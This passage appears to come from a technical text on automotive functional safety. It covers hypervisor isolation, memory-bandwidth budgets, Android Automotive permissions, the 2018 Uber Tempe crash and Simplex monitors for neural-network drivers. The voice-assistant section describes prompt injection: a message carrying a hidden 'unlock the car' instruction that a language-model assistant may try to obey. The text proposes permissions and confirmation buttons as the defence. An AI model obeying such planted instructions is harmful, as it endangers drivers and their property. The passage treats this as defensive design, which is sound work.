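A separate ECU gives the driving software its own processor, memory and clock, and usually its own power regulator. If the radio's ECU overheats or its program crashes, the driving software loses at most the radio's messages. On a shared chip, one failed power regulator can stop the dashboard and the driver assistance together. A bug in the hypervisor can affect every partition, so the maker has to develop it to the highest ASIL of any software that depends on it.

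Software functions that share hardware can have widely different safety levels. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes shared hardware that runs braking and steering at ASIL D, camera and radar processing at ASIL B, and entertainment at QM.

Benz and colleagues point out that partitions also share caches, on-chip connections and memory. The speed of one partition therefore depends on what the others are doing, a problem that separate ECUs did not have.

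If a carmaker keeps the brake controller in its own ECU, a failure of the central chip disables the assistance functions, but the brake pedal still works.

### Memory, devices and cores

A memory protection unit could have separated the tasks in Toyota's throttle controller, while a hypervisor separates entire operating systems with a second page table. An operating system's own page table translates the addresses a program uses into memory addresses, in blocks called pages. Under a hypervisor, the processor translates the result again, using a table that only the hypervisor can change.

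Suppose the entertainment system writes to page 500 in its own numbering of memory. The second table maps this write to page 90,500 of real memory. The driver-assistance software occupies real pages 10,000 to 40,000, and no entry in the entertainment system's second table maps to them. An intruder who controls the entertainment system can rewrite that system's own page table but still cannot reach those pages.

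Devices that copy data without the processor's help need a similar table. The hardware uses the label on each of their requests to select the right table, so the hypervisor can assign the Wi-Fi device to the entertainment partition and let it copy data only within that partition's memory. The hypervisor also controls which processor core receives each device's interrupts, the signals that make a core stop its current work. If Wi-Fi interrupts went to the core that runs the lane-keeping software, a flood of network packets would leave that software less time to run.

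The simplest way to divide processor time is to give each partition its own cores. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Jailhouse, a hypervisor that assigns each partition a fixed set of cores, memory and devices at the start. An endless loop in the music player can then use up only the entertainment partition's cores. The disadvantage is that the driver assistance cannot use idle entertainment cores, however busy it is.

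For the most critical functions, a chip can include separate safety cores. Andreasyan and colleagues cite Andes Technology's D45-SE, which received ASIL D certification in 2025. It has two cores that run the same instructions in lockstep, and a circuit that compares their results. If radiation flips a bit in one core, the comparison reveals the fault. It cannot reveal a bug in the program, because both cores would produce the same wrong result.

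### How memory traffic breaks a deadline

Fixed cores don't guarantee that a task finishes on time. Suppose a lane-keeping task is due every 10 milliseconds and needs 4 when it runs alone, 2 for calculation and 2 for waiting on memory. The entertainment partition then starts loading a detailed map, and each of the task's memory accesses takes five times as long:

$$2 + 5 \times 2 = 12\ \text{ms}$$

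The task misses its deadline by 2 milliseconds, although nobody has touched its data or its core. If the hypervisor limits the entertainment partition's memory traffic so that each access takes at most twice as long, the time becomes

$$2 + 2 \times 2 = 6\ \text{ms}$$

The limit reduces the overall slowdown from a factor of 3 to 1.5, and the task finishes with 4 milliseconds to spare.

A designer has to plan with the slowed times. Suppose the same core must also run a second task that needs 3 milliseconds alone in the same period. Together the tasks need 7 milliseconds without interference but 10.5 with a slowdown of 1.5, so they no longer fit in the 10-millisecond period. At that slowdown, the core loses a third of its capacity to sharing and has room for only 6.7 milliseconds of work in every 10.

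Slowdowns of this size occur on real chips. In *H-MBR*, Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025) used a board with four cores that share a cache. One core ran Linux and a set of automotive test programs while the other three wrote continuously to a buffer as large as the cache. The worst-affected program took up to 2.3 times as long as it did alone. That slowdown would stretch the 4-millisecond task to 9.2 milliseconds, just inside its deadline. The test was deliberately harsh, but it does not rule out a larger slowdown under another workload.

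### Cache colours and memory budgets

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. When partitions share one, the entertainment software can push out the driving software's data, which the processor must then fetch again from the slower main memory.

Cache colouring prevents one partition from overwriting another's data in a shared cache, and it needs no special hardware. The address of a memory page determines which part of the cache, called a colour, can hold it. If a 1-megabyte cache has 16 colours, the hypervisor can give the driver assistance only pages of 4 colours and the entertainment system only those of the other 12. The driver assistance then has a quarter of a megabyte of cache that no other partition can overwrite.

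Colouring removes only some of the delay. In *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023), Martins and Pinto report that interference added as much as 105 percentage points to one program's running time. With colouring, the program still took about 58% longer than it did alone with the whole cache. Interference accounted for 38 of those points, so the other 20 probably came from the smaller cache. Cache misses fell to the level without interference, so the remaining interference must arise elsewhere, for instance in the memory controller.

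A memory-bandwidth budget limits this remaining delay. In the system that Oliveira and colleagues built, it works as follows:

1. The designer gives each partition a number of memory accesses for each short period, and the hypervisor divides them among the partition's cores.
2. A counter in each core counts that core's accesses.
3. If a core uses up its share, the counter triggers an interrupt and the hypervisor makes the core wait.
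4. At the end of the period, a timer resets the count and the core continues.

A core limited to 100 accesses every 10 microseconds, at 64 bytes per access, can move at most 640 megabytes a second. Oliveira and colleagues report that strict budgets for the non-critical partition completely removed the critical program's slowdown.

The period must not be too short, because each reset takes processor time. Resets slowed the non-critical partition by 14.3% when the period was 1 microsecond, by 2% at 2 microseconds and by less than 1% at 10 microseconds. A strict budget slows a partition more than the resets do, because the partition spends part of its time waiting, so the map loads more slowly.

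### Long transfers on the on-chip bus

The counters sit inside processor cores, so they don't limit a graphics processor or a camera accelerator that accesses memory directly. Benz and colleagues instead limit memory access at the chip's interconnect, where the limit can cover every device.

An accelerator can request a burst of up to 256 pieces of data, while a processor core usually requests a few. If the interconnect alternates between their requests, the core waits for an entire burst each time. Benz and colleagues' design also splits bursts into small fragments, so the core's request can go ahead after the next fragment. In their tests, this cut the core's delay from 266 clock cycles to 11.

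An accelerator can also reserve the connection for a write and then leave it idle while waiting for the data. The design prevents this by holding each write in a buffer until all its data has arrived.

A delay of 266 cycles lasts about a quarter of a microsecond on a 1-gigahertz chip, so a task that makes 10,000 requests with this delay would lose about 2.7 milliseconds, more than a quarter of a 10-millisecond period.

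With the fragments, the critical program ran at up to 68% of the speed it reached alone. At that speed, the 4-millisecond task takes about 5.9 milliseconds. When Benz and colleagues also gave the core a larger share of the bandwidth, the speed rose above 95%, or about 4.2 milliseconds for the same task. The added circuits took up less than 2% of the chip's area, so a maker that designs its own chip can include this protection at little expense, but nobody can add it to a chip already in a car.

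### A label for each program

Some chips label memory requests too coarsely to tell one core's requests from another's. RISC-V Worlds, a proposed specification for chips that use the open RISC-V instruction set, addresses this by assigning each program or device to a "world" and labeling each request with that world's number. A checker in front of the memory or device uses the number and a list of permitted addresses to decide whether to allow the request. In the version that Cunha and colleagues describe, a chip can distinguish 32 worlds, and recent proposals raise this to 128.

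In tests on a reprogrammable chip, the checker added two clock cycles to every single-word request from a copying device, regardless of the configuration. IOPMP, a competing RISC-V specification, added at least three. It searches groups of rules one after another, so a match in the eighth group took ten cycles. For a task with a deadline, the constant delay matters more than the one cycle saved, because the designer can calculate the worst case by adding two cycles to every access.

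Cunha and colleagues estimate that the checker, with 16 rules, adds about 15% to the area of a simple single-core chip. Their more compact way of storing permissions saves up to about 5% of the chip's area in the largest configurations. The estimates come from a reprogrammable chip, so they are better for comparing the designs than for predicting how much area the checker would take up in a finished product.

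### Who may change the rules

Software updates create a further problem because permissions may have to change while the car is running. Suppose the communication software receives an update into a buffer, and a separate partition must check the file before installation. The chip should transfer the buffer to that partition so that the communication software cannot alter the file during the check. If only the hypervisor can change permissions, every transfer has to wait for it.

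A chip can instead let a partition change selected rules itself. *Reconfiguring System-Level Protection Through Bounded Delegation in RISC-V MCUs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the surveyed chips control who may change a rule but not what the new rule may permit. A partition allowed to change the rule for one buffer could therefore extend that rule to cover another partition's memory.

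The design gives each rule an owner and requires any new range to lie within limits set by a previous owner. Suppose the communication software owns a rule limited to addresses 1000 to 1999. The checker would let it narrow the range to 1000–1499, but would refuse a change to 1000–2999 and keep the old rule in force. This applies least privilege to the power to grant privileges. In the update test, a direct handover took 89.5% less time than one through the hypervisor, and the check did not slow ordinary memory accesses.

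### A device that never answers

A faulty device can also block the chip by not replying to requests. AXI4, a widely used standard for on-chip connections, sets no time limit for a reply. If a memory controller stalls, a core waiting for its data may wait forever. Other requests then queue behind the first, and the driving software can stop because of a fault in a device it uses only occasionally.

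*Scalable AXI4 Transaction Monitoring for Mixed-Criticality SoCs* (Liang, Benz and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor placed between the interconnect and each such device. The monitor counts the cycles since the last expected event. If the count passes a limit, it blocks new requests and answers the waiting ones with an error message, so the cores can continue. If the device itself is at fault, the monitor also requests that the device be reset.

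The team built versions that watch each step of a transfer, each channel of the connection, or only the completion of a transfer:

| What the monitor watches | Area in thousand logic gates | Median detection time in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | 40.6 | 191 |
| Each channel | 25.7 | 213 |
| Completion only | 4.4 | 712 |

At 1 gigahertz, 712 cycles is 0.7 microseconds, which hardly matters to a task with a 10-millisecond deadline. The larger versions mainly help with diagnosis, because they show where in the transfer the fault occurred. A designer could therefore use the smallest version for most devices and a larger one where engineers need to trace faults.

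To test the monitors, Liang and colleagues injected 1.2 million faults in simulation, one per run, into a copying device and a memory controller. They report that no fault that violated the AXI4 protocol or stalled a transfer escaped detection. But between 81% and 95% of the faults had no visible effect, and of the rest, even the most detailed monitor could detect only 18% to 36%, depending on where the team injected the fault. Most of the undetected faults left the transfer well formed but could corrupt its data, and detecting those requires error-correcting codes or a similar check on the data.

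The test also used memory with a fixed response time, so the team could set each time limit just above it without causing false alarms. With memory whose response time varies, a tight limit would sometimes cut off a healthy device, and a loose one would delay fault detection.

### A robot arm with and without partitions

Yen and colleagues measured what partitions do for a complete control system, though in an industrial robot arm rather than a car. Its controller exchanges messages with the motors every millisecond, while other software on the same four-core chip processes images and other sensor data. The team recorded the message times for 10 minutes without partitions. They then gave the control software its own partition under Jailhouse, replayed the same workload and recorded the times again:

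| Deviation from the normal 1-millisecond cycle | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.6 µs | 2.0 µs |
| Limit that 99% of cycles stayed within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Largest deviation | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Share of cycles more than 50 µs off | 2.04% | 0% |

The largest deviation without partitions was nearly a third of a cycle, which is serious for motors that have to move together. But the controller did not miss a cycle in either recording, so the partitions increased the safety margin, but there was no failure for them to prevent. The experiment covers one kind of workload and does not show how much each protection contributed.

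The design also includes a small safety partition with direct control of the motor power, brakes and emergency stop. It stops the robot if the control software stops sending values or sends values outside set limits, and only an operator can restart the robot. Another service lets technicians adjust settings such as the maximum force. It checks each new value, and if an update fails, the controller keeps using the last settings that worked. The Yorktown's engine controls needed this kind of fallback. Yen and colleagues did not test these parts by injecting faults, so their measurements support only the claims about timing.

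### Vehicle properties in Android Automotive

A hypervisor can keep the entertainment software out of the driving software's memory, but drivers still expect the touch screen to control the heating and locks. Android Automotive, the version of Android that runs a car's own screen, handles such functions through vehicle properties, which are numbered values that an app can read or, in some cases, change. Android Developers' *VehiclePropertyIds* includes properties for the position of the accelerator pedal, whether the anti-lock brakes are active, and the time gap that the adaptive cruise control keeps to the car ahead.

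Suppose an app wants to set the driver's side of the cabin to 21 degrees:

1. The app's developer declares that it needs the permission to control the climate.
2. Android checks whether the app may have this permission. According to the source code of the Android Open Source Project, it is available only to apps that carry the system's own signature or have privileged status, which normally means that the carmaker installed them.
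3. The app sends a request that contains the property's number, the part of the cabin and the value 21.
4. Android checks the permission and passes the request to the vehicle hardware abstraction layer, the software that communicates with the car's ECUs.
5. The climate ECU changes the temperature.

A game from an app store fails at the second step. Even preinstalled apps receive only the permissions listed for them. For example, one list from the Android Open Source Project permits the app that draws the system's menus to control the climate and audio volume, among other things.

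Permissions are not always divided this finely. Carmakers can define their own properties, and according to the Android Open Source Project's *Vendor properties*, one permission covers all of them by default. If a maker keeps this default and adds properties for the ambient lighting and the tailgate, an app that is given permission to use the lighting property can also use the tailgate property. To prevent this, the maker has to set up separate permissions.

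COVESA, an industry alliance, goes further in its *Android Vehicle Data Requirements*, asking for separate read and write permissions for each property. Pleos, Hyundai's vehicle software platform, already separates reading from writing, but for groups of properties. According to Pleos' *Vehicle permission*, an app needs one permission to read the state of the doors and another to control them.

These permissions work only while Android is uncompromised. An intruder who takes over the operating system, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep's head unit, can skip the fourth step and send requests directly. The partition or gateway on the driving side therefore has to apply its own rules to every request, whichever app seems to have sent it.

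### What a voice assistant may request

Carmakers are also adding assistants based on language models, which can act on a sentence such as "I'm cold". In January 2026 Qualcomm announced a collaboration with Google on software agents that personalize the car for its driver. Unlike with an ordinary app, the developer cannot list in advance everything such an assistant might request. It can misinterpret the driver's words or follow instructions in text that somebody else wrote, such as a web page or a message it reads aloud.

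A maker could limit the damage with permissions like those in Pleos. An assistant that only answers "Are the doors locked?" needs permission to read the state of the doors, not to control them. If a message contains the hidden instruction "unlock the car", the assistant may try to obey, but the system will block the command.

An assistant that can also unlock the doors needs the second permission, and a permission alone cannot distinguish the driver's wish from the message's. A separate program should therefore check each request before it reaches the car. This program should be simple and contain no language model, so that engineers can test all its rules. A cautious maker might choose these:

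| Request | Assistant's authority | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read the outside temperature | Allowed | None |
| Set the cabin temperature | Allowed | Between 16 and 28 degrees |
| Unlock the doors | May propose | Car stationary, driver presses a button |
| Shorten the cruise-control gap | May propose | Driver presses a button, driving software enforces a minimum |
| Brake, steer or accelerate | None | |

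The button matters because even a rare mistake happens often in a large fleet. Suppose a million cars each handle five spoken requests a day, and the assistant wrongly turns one request in 100,000 into a command to unlock the doors. Without the button, a car would unlock its doors by mistake 50 times a day across the fleet.

The confirmation button must be outside the assistant's control, and the car should show the exact action, such as "Unlock all doors", in wording the assistant cannot change. Otherwise a manipulated assistant could show the driver a harmless action to confirm while requesting a different one from the car.

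If the driver has to press the button to confirm every change of temperature, pressing it soon becomes a habit, and the driver may approve an unlock request without reading it. The maker should therefore let the assistant set the temperature freely and require the button only for actions that could hurt somebody or let a thief in.

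## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: an AI driver without an independent brake

Unlike a voice assistant, software that drives a car needs authority over the brakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its factory-fitted emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Most of the evidence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the factual reports behind it.

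### Three ways to brake the car

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified. It had three layers of protection against a collision:

- Uber's automated driving system did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. It used radars, cameras and a lidar, a roof-mounted laser scanner that measures distances.
- Volvo's factory systems included a collision warning for the driver and automatic emergency braking for when the driver did not react. They had their own radar and camera.
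- A human operator sat in the driver's seat and could take over at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber required operators to hover over the steering wheel and brake pedal.

Volvo's systems worked when the operator drove by hand and switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to set this up. No federal vehicle standard required either system, so Uber didn't violate one by disabling them.

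The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says Uber and Volvo agreed on two reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's system drove the car. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system could misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to obey if both systems tried to brake. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber officials also said Volvo had designed the car for a human driver.

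Streetsblog LA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes another explanation from the NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber said it had disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". In the final report, Uber gives a similar reason for its separate decision to hold back its own system's braking.

### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

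Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software labelled her repeatedly but never as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the last two |
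| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Suppose it detects a person 6 metres to the left of the car's path and, half a second later, 5.3 metres from it. From the two positions, the software can calculate that the person is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in less than four seconds. If the label changes between the two measurements, the software has only the second position and cannot calculate a speed.

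Keeping the same label for an object did not help much either, because the software predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and their training covered such crossings.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. The object was Herzberg, who was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

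### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. During that second, the operator could take over but received no alert.

After the one-second delay, the car braked only if it could still avoid the collision within those two limits. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

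In Tempe the emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph about 22 metres from Herzberg. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The one-second delay was only part of the problem. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the car had left. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. The speeds recorded in the crash allow a rough estimate of what other rules would have achieved:

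| Braking rule from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the same point |
|---|---|
| Uber's rule at the time | 39 mph |
| No delay, same limits | 30–35 mph |
| No delay, braking builds up four times as fast | 22–23 mph |
| The same, but up to 0.92 g | 12–15 mph |

A slower car also arrives later, which gives a pedestrian more time to get out of the way. The damage to the car was slightly to the right of centre, so Herzberg had probably crossed more than half the car's width.

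### A driving system that checked itself

Uber deliberately took automatic control of the Tempe car's brakes away from a finished product and gave it solely to an unfinished system, whereas intruders reached the Jeep's steering through boundaries that its designers had left weak.

Systems like Uber's rely on machine learning, which derives its rules from examples, so engineers cannot list in advance everything the software will misidentify. But Uber's design made misidentification much more dangerous, because the software discarded an object's past positions when its label changed, treated unknown objects as stationary and withheld braking. Different design rules might have stopped the car even with the same wrong labels.

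During the one-second delay, the software checked whether the emergency was real using the same sensors and labels it had used to detect it. As with Toyota's throttle, a monitor needs its own inputs and the ability to act alone. Volvo's system also had to recognize a pedestrian and could have failed, but it would not have used Uber's labels or lost her position when they changed.

### Volvo's 20 simulations

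Volvo simulated what its systems would have done in 20 variations of the crash, changing Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the emergency brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, slowing down gave her time to walk out of the car's path, so it did not have to stop.

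The warning alone might have been enough. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop, so the operator would have had 1.3 seconds to look up and apply the brakes fully. That is possible but tight for somebody watching a screen.

These results have several limits:

- Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, though the crash happened at night.
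- Each simulated pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed.
- The variations were not equally likely, so 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% chance of avoiding the crash.
- The system handled pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph. The car was right at that limit, and only because it was slowing for a planned turn.
- Volvo's system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian. From 43 mph that leaves 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph.

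Volvo also had an interest in the result, but independent tests broadly support it. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a track with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In European safety tests, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph.

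David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, told Claims Journal (2018) that Volvo's system might have prevented the death. In Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash From Being Fatal*, Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports doubted that such a system would necessarily stop in time at that speed, but he expected it to make the crash less severe. There is strong evidence that Volvo's brake would have greatly reduced the impact speed, but weaker evidence that it would have prevented the collision.

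### Two commands for one brake

Uber's concern about conflicting commands was reasonable. Suppose the driving software commands gentle braking of 1 m/s² for a turn while the emergency brake commands 9 m/s². If the brake module always gives the driving software priority, the car brakes at 1 m/s² and the emergency brake has no effect. If it averages the commands, the car brakes at 5 m/s². If it follows whichever command arrived last, the braking alternates between 1 and 9 m/s².

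A simple solution is to take the stronger request:

$$a_{\text{brake}} = \max(a_{\text{driving}},\ a_{\text{emergency}})$$

The car then brakes at 9 m/s². Neither system can cancel the other's braking, and if the emergency brake fails silently, the driving software can still brake normally. The rule also fits least privilege, because it lets the emergency brake add braking but not steer, accelerate or release the brakes. The car must also cut engine power whenever the emergency brake acts, or the driving software could keep accelerating against it.

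Two independent systems rarely miss the same hazard, but their false alarms add up, because the car stops unnecessarily whenever either one detects a hazard that isn't there.

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Over that distance, an emergency brake with one false alarm every 10,000 miles would have caused about 56 needless hard stops, and each could have led the car behind to hit the test car. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these rear-end crashes to false alarms, but they show why Uber worried about sudden braking.

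Braking can also interfere with steering, because both use the same tyre grip. If the tyres can provide 0.92 g in total and the emergency brake uses 0.8 g, the grip left for steering is

$$\sqrt{0.92^2 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.45\ \text{g}$$

or about half the original amount. A swerve that would have avoided a pedestrian may then fail. In Tempe the conflict could actually have arisen, since Uber's software planned its swerve 0.1 seconds before Volvo's simulated brake would have acted. Braking was the better choice there, because the swerve went the way Herzberg was walking.

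After the crash, Uber and Volvo chose a rule that gives priority to either Uber's driving software or Volvo's emergency braking, depending on the circumstances. This rule can keep the emergency braking from spoiling a good swerve, but the component that judges the circumstances must not make the same mistakes as the driving software. A simpler rule is to always apply the stronger of the two braking requests, which takes only one comparison that engineers can test thoroughly. For a test car with unproven software, that simplicity is probably worth some spoiled swerves and extra hard stops.

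### The operator as the last brake

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up only in the last second. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity.

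An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. According to the NTSB, the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a curve. This estimate is cautious, because the car was 243 feet away when it left the curve and needed about 73 feet to stop, which leaves 2.6 seconds to start braking at 45 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Its findings include the disabled Volvo systems and the braking rule, but its statement of the cause does not explicitly mention them. The NTSB treated the touch-screen design similarly in its report on the McCain.

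Uber had a team for technical system safety but no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to the safety of its road tests. Its policy banned phones. Managers rarely checked the video from the cameras inside the cars, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018. In autumn 2017 Uber reduced each car's crew from two people to one, partly to run more cars.

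The operator deliberately broke the rules, and it is fair to hold her responsible. But Uber relied on her alone for emergency braking in the situations its software could not handle. The NTSB wrote that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. She had completed the same route 73 times. She was unavailable to brake a third of the time, and a braking system with that record would fail any safety review. An independent automatic brake would have been more effective than another warning about phones.

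### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then, Uber and Volvo had overcome two real obstacles to keeping Volvo's warning and emergency brake active while Uber's software drove. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies had agreed on a priority rule for their systems.

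Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera alerted the one in the driver's seat if they looked away for several seconds.

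In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the stopping distance it would at 45 mph, so its software has more time to confirm a hazard before braking hard.

The NTSB also asked Uber to complete a full safety management system. It closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Another developer has acquired Uber's self-driving group.

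Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, have no operator on board to brake in an emergency. Waymo says in its safety report that the cars have backup systems, including independent collision avoidance, that scan the road immediately ahead and behind. According to the company, these are meant to prevent a collision or make it less severe if the main system does not detect or respond to an object. To judge how independent the backup is, an outside assessor would need to know whether it has its own sensors and which system controls the brakes when the two systems' commands conflict.

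## Supervising a neural network that controls a vehicle

Uber's software checked its own braking decisions, and part of it was trained on examples. Some carmakers now use trained software for much more of the driving. In some recent cars, a neural network takes camera images and produces the path the car should follow. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the outputs match the examples.

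A neural network that controls a vehicle reverses the usual isolation problem, because the software that engineers can verify least is now on the safety-critical side of the boundary. The Jeep's designers had to keep a poorly protected head unit away from the steering, and they could have removed most of the connection between the two. Designers can't isolate a neural network from the steering in the same way, because it has to steer the vehicle.

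### Why isolation and testing are not enough

Isolation can protect the brake controller's memory and processor time from a neural network, but the controller will still carry out a wrong command if it arrives in a valid message.

Developing the network to the brake controller's ASIL, the alternative that ISO 26262 allows, is also impractical because engineers did not write the network's rules and cannot review them line by line. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls such components inherently unverifiable and cites work in which changing a single pixel of an image drastically changed a network's output. Mathematical methods can prove some properties of networks, but the paper notes that they do not scale to the large ones that drive cars.

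The software underneath the network is also hard to trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks usually run on Linux and on large programming frameworks whose developers did not follow safety practices. Graphics processors shorten the average computing time but make individual times vary widely, so a correct steering command can arrive too late.

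### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a way to use software that nobody can verify in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture has three parts:

- A complex controller performs well but may contain errors. In a car this can be the neural network.
- A fallback controller is simple enough to verify, though it performs less well. It might only brake in a straight line.
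- A monitor with switching logic decides which of them controls the vehicle, and it must switch while the fallback can still recover.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify. The system lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker then checks the order in a single pass. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, a slow program that has been proven correct sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

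Driving has no such test of correctness, because several steering commands may be reasonable at the same moment. Sha's solution is to have a monitor check the state a command would lead to. The monitor allows the command, even a clumsy one, if the fallback could still recover from that state, and rejects it if recovery might be impossible.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a complex flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha also describes a hospital pump that delivers morphine when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

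According to Sha, engineers must prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, that the simple software always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers assumed. The first two requirements are freedom from interference through memory and timing, so Simplex adds to isolation rather than replacing it.

### The last moment to switch

Suppose a network is driving a car at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stopped truck. The fallback can brake at 6 m/s², but the brakes take effect only 0.3 seconds after the monitor decides to switch. The monitor must assume that the network does the worst it can during that time, which in this car means accelerating at 3 m/s². The car then travels

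$$20 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.3^2 \approx 6.1\ \text{m}$$

and reaches a speed of 20.9 m/s. From that speed it needs

$$\frac{20.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 36.4\ \text{m}$$

to stop. The monitor must therefore switch with at least about 42.5 metres left.

A network that brakes gently at 3 m/s² and stops 3 metres short of the truck would begin braking about 70 metres away, so the monitor would not intervene. If the network does nothing, the monitor must intervene before the gap closes to 42 metres, even if the network was about to brake, because at that distance it is too late to guarantee a stop.

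The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 42.5 m |
| Network keeps a constant speed before the switch | 39.3 m |
| Monitor checks only every 0.1 s | 45.7 m |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 78.9 m |

Using the second row would save 3.2 metres, but if the network did accelerate, the car would hit the truck at 6.2 m/s (14 mph). The last row shows that the monitor also needs an estimate of how slippery the road is, or must always use the worst-case value.

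### Where the distance comes from

The calculation is useless if the distance comes from the network that the monitor supervises. If the network overestimates distances by 25%, the truck is only 34 metres away when the network reports 42.5 metres. The monitor switches to the fallback as designed and the fallback brakes at full strength, but the car still hits the truck at about 10 m/s (23 mph). If the network fails to detect the truck, the monitor has no distance to compare with its limit and never switches.

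The monitor therefore needs its own measurement. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that uses a lidar and a conventional geometric program to detect obstacles. The program does not classify them, since a car has to stop for a truck or a fallen tree alike. Its designers could prove that it detects an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

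$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of 0.01 for $k$ and 0.2 metres for $b$, the guarantee at 42.5 metres covers only obstacles at least 63 centimetres high. It covers a 30-centimetre box only within 10 metres. Under the braking assumptions above, a car can stop within 10 metres from about 8.5 m/s (19 mph), so at 20 m/s nothing guarantees that it will stop for the box. The designer has to limit the speed or accept the gap.

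### A pendulum and a rover with two isolated domains

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex on a single chip, using a hypervisor to separate two domains. The "rich" domain ran Linux and the neural network. The "safe" domain held the fallback controller and the monitor, and only it could operate the motors. They tried the design on two machines.

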